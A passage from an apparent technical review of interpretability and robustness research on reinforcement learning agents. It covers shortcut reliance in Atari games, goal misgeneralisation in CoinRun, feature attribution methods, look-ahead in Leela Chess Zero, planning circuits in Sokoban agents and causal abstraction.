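Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The comparison with people doesn't establish this for every game, partly because the people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' networks were fixed. The people also always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and a sample of their instructions describes the change to the game, which no agent was told about. Some variations also remove the agents' source of points.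 In Kangaroo, agents had learned to punch monkeys because it earned more points than rescuing the baby kangaroo, so without the monkeys they had no learned way to score. That failure comes from a fault in the reward and doesn't show that the agents relied on a proxy.

The human comparison also doesn't answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because people have seen things change colour all their lives. A network that has only seen boxers of one colour may fail on a red one without having used colour as a proxy for anything. The case for a proxy in Pong is stronger because there is more evidence than the drop in score. The opponent's program makes its paddle's position a good guide to the ball's, one agent's tree explicitly uses the paddle's position, and the deep agents fail when that position is no longer a good guide.

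### Changing the inputs, and a sharper test

How much an agent loses on a modified game also depends on how its designers describe the scene to it. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents with the same network and the same algorithm on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to the player:

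Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p(player)

On HackAtari's variations, the first agent lost 30% of its score and the second lost 4%. If the whole scene shifts sideways, every Δpᵢ stays the same, so a screen can be new to the first agent but familiar to the second. Some of the failures on modified games therefore come from how the input is encoded, and a better encoding can remove them without anyone identifying a proxy.

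This would not necessarily help in Pong, because the tree agent had learned to use the opponent's position relative to its own paddle. Relative positions make both the ball's distance and the opponent's easy to learn from, and an agent that relied on the opponent's would still go wrong when the opponent stopped moving.

A sharper test would record where the agent's paddle goes. An experimenter could put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights, vary each while holding the other fixed, and see which one the agent moves towards. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) made such experiments easier by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the game's state between steps. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games, including Pong, and again found that performance usually fell when they modified the game. They still measured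 the change in total score, which shows that an agent has failed but not whether it was following the ball or the opponent's paddle.

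## CoinRun: attribution inside the network and a goal learned wrongly

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching the buzzsaws, moving enemies or lava in between ends the level. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen, so a program generates a new layout for each level.

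The Pong experiments changed the game but did not show how the deep agents computed their moves. In CoinRun, researchers scored features inside the network, then removed some of them and counted the agent's deaths by cause. Others later found that agents trained on the game learn the wrong goal, which raises the question of whether the attribution could have revealed this.

### Features in a hidden layer

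In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. Its network has no memory and receives one small image at a time. It outputs a value and a probability for each of nine actions. The only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value roughly estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

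Hilton and colleagues studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in the image. At each position, this layer produces 32 numbers, called channels. They collected a few thousand screens and reduced the channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers using a few recurring patterns. They named each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. One feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. The other layers were much harder to interpret.

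A name chosen this way covers only the situations in the examples. The coin feature also responded strongly to a white square at the top left of the screen, which the game shows when the character is moving right at full speed. The examples included no coins in the left half of the screen, because none appears there in ordinary play, so they couldn't show how the feature would respond to a coin behind the character.

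### Integrated gradients

A feature can be active without affecting the output. To measure its effect, Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients. Write the value as V(x) = F(a), where a is the list of the layer's activations for screen x and F is the rest of the network. The score of activation i is

scoreᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, it scales all the activations from zero to their actual values. The score is the activation multiplied by the average gradient along this path. For the braking output min(1, 2x) with the light fully on, the plain gradient is 0. Along the path, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1 and the score is 1 × 1 = 1, which is how much the output falls when the light goes off.

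The scores add up to V(x) − F(0). Hilton and colleagues call positive scores "good news" about reaching the coin and negative scores "bad news". The same formula can score a feature's effect on the probability of an action, though they focused on the value function.

Even when attributions add up to the correct total, a network could split that total among features in more than one way. Hilton and colleagues give the example of coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network might add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another adds 3 for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. Integrated gradients would correctly recover each network's split, but the two networks behave alike in play, and training gives no reason to prefer either. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is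 that this is why some scores had the wrong sign, such as those for a buzzsaw feature, which were positive at one position and negative at the next.

Starting the path at zero is also a choice. *FlyHack* (2026) tested integrated gradients on a vision model wired according to a map of real neural connections, where the true effect of altering each connection was known. The important connections ranked highly whether the experimenters set a connection to zero or replaced it with another value, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the kind of change used to compute them.

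### Blinding the agent

To check their reading of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If v is a feature's direction among the channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activity points along v. If v is the first of two channels, activity of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They made one agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, ran each on 10,000 levels, and counted the failures by what the character had hit.

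| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and barely changed how often the agent died in other ways. The second edit had a similar effect on deaths from enemies moving left. It also increased deaths from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around.

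This is stronger evidence about internal mechanism than anything in the Atari cases. The names predicted which kind of death each edit would cause, and the test measured deaths in play rather than the value that the attribution scores had explained. The test also didn't need an unusual image. An edit can still put the later layers into an unfamiliar state, but if that had disrupted the network generally, the agent would have died in other ways too.

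The last row of the table shows that the original agent died on buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when they were invisible. By that measure, the edit removed only about 39% of the agent's ability to avoid them. Repeating the edit never removed more than about 50% without harming other abilities, so the buzzsaw feature was part of the mechanism, but the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

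### Readable features and varied levels

Hilton and colleagues couldn't find any readable features in a network trained on too few levels. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each one, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops readable features for an aspect of the game, such as the arrangement of objects, if and only if training varies that aspect enough.

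They tested it by training 14 networks, two for each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features were readable, without knowing how many levels that network had trained on. The table shows averages of their published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
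| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels. The judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from the value curves, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

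CoinRun varies the layout of its levels, but the coin is always at the end. If the hypothesis is right, the network should have readable features for objects, but no clean distinction between the coin and the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the far right. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent outside its training levels keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The Pong agents also relied on a proxy, but they mostly lost the ability to play when the proxy failed.

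In training, the agent earned the same reward whether it aimed for the coin or for the right-hand end. Koch and colleagues suggest that it learned to go right because that is a simpler rule for action.

They plotted their failure rates without stating them, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels and reported that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy choosing at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it was seeking coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it was good at avoiding hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

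*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a more informative measure, scoring agents on both the intended goal and the proxy goal in levels where the two differ. An agent that scores well only on the proxy goal has learned the wrong goal, while one that scores badly on both may just be incompetent.

A little variety in the coin's position during training helps a lot. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the more such levels there were, the less often the agents ran past the coin. Koch (as jbkjr) and Langosco also described the work in a post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), where one commenter read the plot as showing that 2% was enough to cut these failures to a third, though agents died or got stuck more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that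 an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Koch and colleagues also found that the agent's value estimate had wrongly learned something like "be at the end wall", while its policy had learned something like "move right". They compared the value on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

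### What a map could have revealed

Hilton and colleagues' maps are the most carefully checked attribution of any agent in this literature, and in the ordinary game they gave the coin positive scores for value. But when jbkjr and Langosco ran the same published network in the altered game, it ignored the coin, just as their own agent did.

The scores may still have been correct, because shapes that looked like a coin beside a wall could raise the network's value. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background activated the coin feature and raised the value from 95% to 98% for a single step. But a PPO agent doesn't use the value to choose its actions, so a map of the value can't show what the agent is heading for. A map of the action probabilities would at least have explained the output that determines what the agent does.

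Even that map could not have shown which goal the agent had learned, because the coin and the end of the level always occur together on ordinary levels. An agent heading for the end could use the coin as a sign that the end is close, so the coin could get a high score under either goal. It could also get a low score under either goal, because an agent pursuing the coin could locate it by the wall next to it. The maps can show that the coin region matters to the output on these screens, but not where the agent would go if the coin were somewhere else.

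Koch and colleagues made their own maps from the gradient of the value function with respect to the pixels, and these highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps gave a useful hint, but the researchers already knew what the agent did when the coin was moved.

When jbkjr and Langosco applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally lost its positive score. No single feature picked out the coin any more. Coins appeared in several features, some mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. Hilton replied in a comment that the agent was clearly heading for the end of the level, but that the attribution maps had problems. The altered game came from a version of CoinRun without the squares that show the character's speed, so its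 screens were less familiar to the network than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. They had also used the altered levels both to choose the features and to score them, so a coin feature with a small effect could have been left out. If the coin did matter less, the early layers might have responded to it less, or the later layers might have made less use of that response. Attribution to a hidden layer could help to distinguish these two possibilities, because each score is an activation multiplied by an average gradient, but it could do so only after someone had moved the coin.

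The agent could also have been tested without new levels, either by erasing the coin from ordinary screens, as Koch and colleagues did for the value function, or by editing the coin feature out of the network. Hilton and colleagues had edited out only the two hazards. If an agent blind to coins had finished ordinary levels as often as before, that would have strongly suggested that it wasn't steering by the coin, although the buzzsaw result shows that it might have had another way to detect the coin.

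*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent and links the DQN agent's diffuse attention to its lower performance. But a link with performance on ordinary levels doesn't show which goal an agent has learned, because an agent can score highly there whether it is seeking the coin or the end of the level.

### Scoring hidden features in language models

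While Hilton and colleagues checked two easily named features, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked 116 in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the relative likelihood of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

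The scores predicted the size of the shift moderately well but barely predicted its direction. For SHAP, the correlation with size was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. The correlations with direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither significantly different from zero. With the neural network, the three methods agreed much more closely with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

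Some of the failure on direction probably comes from the way they averaged the scores. With a linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score is

wⱼ × (mean activation in the test reviews − mean activation in the background reviews)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. Both sets are random samples of the same kind of review, so the two means are almost equal and the sign of the difference is largely chance. With a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.52, the score is −0.04, and another sample could easily make it positive. The weights alone predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem and did better than the averages, but the correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

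The test is also mismatched, because the scores explain the classifier while the interventions measure GPT-2. A feature could help the classifier recognise a good review without influencing GPT-2's next word, so a score that is right about the classifier could still be wrong about GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the scores on sentences with a known change. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the scores had an accuracy of 0.79 in identifying the features whose activity had changed, where guessing would give 0.5. When they deleted a sentence's only opinion word, the accuracy was 0.52. They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

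*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effect of removing pieces of text from the reasoning of two newer models. The correlation is lower when the comparison includes every piece, probably because most of them have scores near zero, where noise matters more.

A simple game with a known rule could provide a clearer standard for checking explanations of an agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent that sorts objects into buckets under one of two hidden rules. The agent has to infer which rule applies from whether the game accepts its moves. The experimenters know the rule, so they can compare the agent's internal features with it.

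### From single actions to outcomes

Many language models now learn to reason and use tools through reinforcement learning. An explanation of one word or one action may then miss what matters, which is whether the whole attempt succeeds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, extend integrated gradients to this case:

score(h) = (h − h′) × ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂h dα

Here h is a hidden component's activation, h′ is its baseline, and J is the outcome, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The gradient is taken at points between h′ and h. Correctness has no gradient, so the researchers use a technique from reinforcement learning. They take the gradient of the log-probability of each word the model chose and weight it by how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. To check the scores, they amplify the top-scoring components and let the model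 reason again, which they report can improve its reasoning. This is evidence that the components affect the outcome, but it doesn't show what they compute.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) directly compares attribution methods on policies that control robots. It replaces the blocks of input that a method ranks highest, reruns the task from the same starting point, and measures how much success falls. Ranking blocks by their effect on the whole task scored 0.810, against 0.670 for ranking them by their effect on the immediate action and 0.278 for a random order. In the reverse test, which keeps only the top blocks, no method scored above 0.104, so a few blocks can be necessary for success but far from sufficient.

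*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) looks for the earlier events, such as search results, that led a language agent to take an action. It adds the events to the agent's context in order and records how much each one raises the probability of the action. If two search results contain the same fact, this method may attribute the action entirely to the first, although the agent would have done the same without it.

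Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest equivalent of CoinRun for language agents in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on factual questions, which call for web search, and maths problems, which call for running code. During training, they attached a cue, such as a line naming a web index as the source, only to the factual questions. After training, they attached it to maths problems too. On one set of school problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time with the cue and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same (83.0% and 84.4%), so anyone checking only the answers would have missed the change in tool use.

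The matching experiment put cues suggesting code on the maths problems and had no clear effect on factual questions. During training the agent had improved a great deal at factual questions but hardly at all at maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since cues suggesting code had little effect even when they were put on the factual questions.

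They also varied how reliably a cue accompanied search in training. The cue was an instruction to put the answer between tags. The table shows how much searches increased on harder maths problems when the cue was present.

| Share of cued training questions that called for search | Rise in searches, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
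| 50% | 2.1 |

As in CoinRun, breaking the coincidence in some training examples weakened the proxy, but here it took many more examples. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may be partly due to chance. Penalizing unnecessary tool calls, as judged by another language model, almost completely removed the effect even when the cue always coincided with search.

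## Chess and Sokoban: plans found inside the network

Hilton and colleagues edited the CoinRun network to remove its response to objects on the screen, such as buzzsaws. In chess and in the puzzle game Sokoban, a good move often depends on what could happen later, such as a checkmate two moves ahead. A map of the input can highlight the pieces involved, but it can't show future moves. To find out whether a network uses future moves, researchers have looked for them in its activations and then changed those activations.

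### Which pieces a move depends on

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, a perturbation method that Huber and colleagues later compared with others on Atari games. In chess, SARFA removes one piece at a time (never a king) and records how the values of the available moves change.

Its designers wanted to fix two faults in earlier maps. In one of their example positions, White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen and is protected by a white knight. White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes every move worse, so the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues both highlight it. A black pawn is also irrelevant, but removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a map that adds up changes over all the moves highlights the pawn.

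SARFA first converts the values into shares that add up to 1. For the chosen move â,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

where the sum is over the legal moves a, and s′ is the board without the piece. Δp is large if the chosen move gets worse relative to the others. SARFA then leaves out the chosen move, works out the shares of the other moves among themselves, and measures how far removing the piece shifts them. This distance, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares stay the same. The score S is low if either Δp or K is low:

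K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and two alternatives have values of 1 and 0. The scores below use made-up values for the board after each removal. Iyer and colleagues' score is how much the chosen move's value falls.

| Piece removed | New values | Iyer and colleagues' score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −3, −4, −5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
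| White knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA gives the queen a score of zero, as intended. It ranks the pawn below the knight but still gives it about three-quarters of the knight's score, whereas the simpler difference gives the pawn zero.

To test the maps, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, each with one correct move, and used the majority view. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers also gave 15 puzzles to 40 club-level players, with or without a map.

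| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper describes Iyer and colleagues' maps as marginally better than no map, but in its own results, people who saw those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as people who saw no map.

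Both tests measure whether a map picks out the pieces that matter in chess, not whether it is faithful to the agent. The agent was Stockfish, a program that did not learn by reinforcement. It searches through possible continuations and, in the version tested, judged positions by a handwritten formula. Because its values are usually right in a puzzle, the map comes close to environment causation, showing which pieces the move needs to work. Another strong program should produce a similar map, however it chose its moves.

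In one position, Stockfish gives up its queen on h7, and the SARFA map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The sacrifice works because Black's king has to take the queen, and the rook then gives checkmate on h5 while the bishop guards the king's escape square. A good player can work out this sequence from the highlighted pieces, but the map doesn't show it. SARFA also can't score an empty square, because there is no piece to remove, so the map often doesn't highlight the squares where later moves will land.

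### Later moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for those later moves inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. They studied the network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen within its 15 layers.

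The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. An experimenter can therefore change the numbers stored for one square without changing those stored for the others.

Many positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept only the about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

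Their main technique was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with a piece added or missing. Then they ran the puzzle again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move became less likely, the original activations must have held information the network needed. They chose alterations that greatly changed the full network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so the test would target whatever the full network does better.

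They measured the effect in log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and those where the first and third moves land. These largest effects averaged 0.55.

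They then looked at how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often connects the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. If the third move is a rook move, rook heads could help the network compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose winning line continues beyond the third move, and blocked those heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. In 60% of the puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information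 from a random square instead, had little effect.

They also trained a probe, a small model that extracts information from a network's activations. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

The experiment on piece heads makes it less likely that the network merely recognises important squares without considering a sequence of moves, because the effect depended on which piece would arrive at the square. The selection of puzzles limits how far the result extends. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of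 chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

### Winning moves that the network discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They identified the top move at each layer by switching off the contributions of later layers. Often the top move at a middle layer was the winning one, but the network's final output was a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

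Repeating the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles showed that the look-ahead was still there. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the move with up to 79% accuracy. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. The training target didn't cause these errors, because the search that the network learns to imitate favours the winning move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

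The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe play. When they pushed the activations in layer 13 in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but the push did more than stop the last layers from overriding earlier solutions, because in a general set of puzzles the network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before.

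A correct account of one mechanism may fail to predict the action, because another mechanism can outweigh the first. An input map has a different limitation, since it could faithfully explain why the network preferred the quiet move without showing that a middle layer had found the checkmate.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied an agent called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which learned from reward without being given a model of what its actions do. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Before every action, it updates all the layers in three rounds, called ticks. It solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. Planning could explain this improvement,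 but so could other mechanisms.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, began by training probes to predict two things about every square: the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes were linear, giving each answer k a score

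scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the square's 32 numbers in one layer and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. They did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network must have done some work to make the answers easy to read.

The researchers then drew the predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows tended to join into paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer path that could work replaced one that could not. When the agent had to wait for five steps (15 ticks), the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well.

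These results don't establish that the agent acts on the plan. A probe can predict what the agent will do from activations that don't influence its behavior. A sufficiently powerful probe might also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on the activations of a randomly initialized network. To test whether the agent uses the plan, researchers can change the activations that encode it and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

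To find out, Bush and colleagues wrote in a different plan by adding a probe's weights to the activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent either walked or pushed a box along. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

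| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still solved the levels, so the new weights had redirected it without breaking it. The controls for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random weights must have worked quite often. The box results in layer 3 give the clearest contrast. The test was fairly easy, because each level had one obvious alternative and the experimenters suppressed the short route at every step.

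### Good predictions with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar probes on another DRC agent, using hard levels from a standard set. They say a network causally represents a plan only if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activations and changing those activations changes the plan to match. The table shows why they required both conditions. The prediction column gives F1, a measure of accuracy that allows for categories of unequal size and has a maximum of 100. The last column counts a success if any of the alternative directions or choices worked.

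| What the probe predicts | Prediction (F1) | Behaviour changed as intended | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but intervening with either had little effect on behaviour. Someone who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that the agent used all four kinds of information. The weak result for the agent's direction also contrasts with the success rates above 90% in Bush and colleagues' hand-made levels, so the outcome of an internal intervention can depend heavily on the levels and on how experimenters edit the activations.

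The box probe also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. A map of the board could not explain this, because the board looks the same when the agent returns to its starting square. Whatever makes it act differently must therefore be in its memory. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent circles to gain time to plan. When they made it wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The plan also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments in other games, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60.

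### The weights that extend a path

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used no probes. The agent's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. They inspected all 96 and found 59 that record future movements, which they called path channels. One kind, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move right.

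The researchers then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased only 37 of them, chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

Editing the channels for box movement changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to probes putting weight on any channel that helps them predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore rely on proxies, just as an agent can.

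The channels are easy to interpret, which makes the weights between them easy to interpret too. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square. Some kernels start a path beside a box or a target. Others extend it by one square in the channel's direction or turn it round a corner, so they contain part of a model of how pushing works. At a wall, the network produces negative activations, and the extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase the dead end. If two routes conflict at the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

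The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing channels left both routes active. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers made the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, because longer paths now stayed stable. They found similar kernels in four other networks they had trained separately. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, so the account is incomplete.

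### Different accounts that pass the same tests

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general standard for claims of this kind. The low-level causes of a network's output are already known, because they are its weights and activations. It is harder to tell whether a simple algorithm is a faithful summary of those causes or a "just-so" story. The paper's standard is that intervening on a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

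Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of letters both match or both fail to match. One algorithm computes L, whether the first pair matches, then R, whether the second does, and answers yes if L and R are the same. For AA BB, the answer is yes. For AB CC, L is false, so running the algorithm on AA BB with the value of L from AB CC changes the answer to no. If the network stores L in certain activations, copying those activations from its run on AB CC into its run on AA BB should also change its answer to no. This is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Activation patching, as in the chess experiments, is a simple case.

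More than one algorithm can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here are two ways to compute it:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

When both inputs are true, the two intermediate steps are both true in the first version and both false in the second, so the versions are incompatible accounts of what happens inside a network. The researchers tested just two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three units. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to groups of units with perfect accuracy under interchange interventions, including matches for both algorithms.

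They also searched in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. This search did not require the interpretations to pass interchange interventions, so it is weaker evidence against the intervention method.

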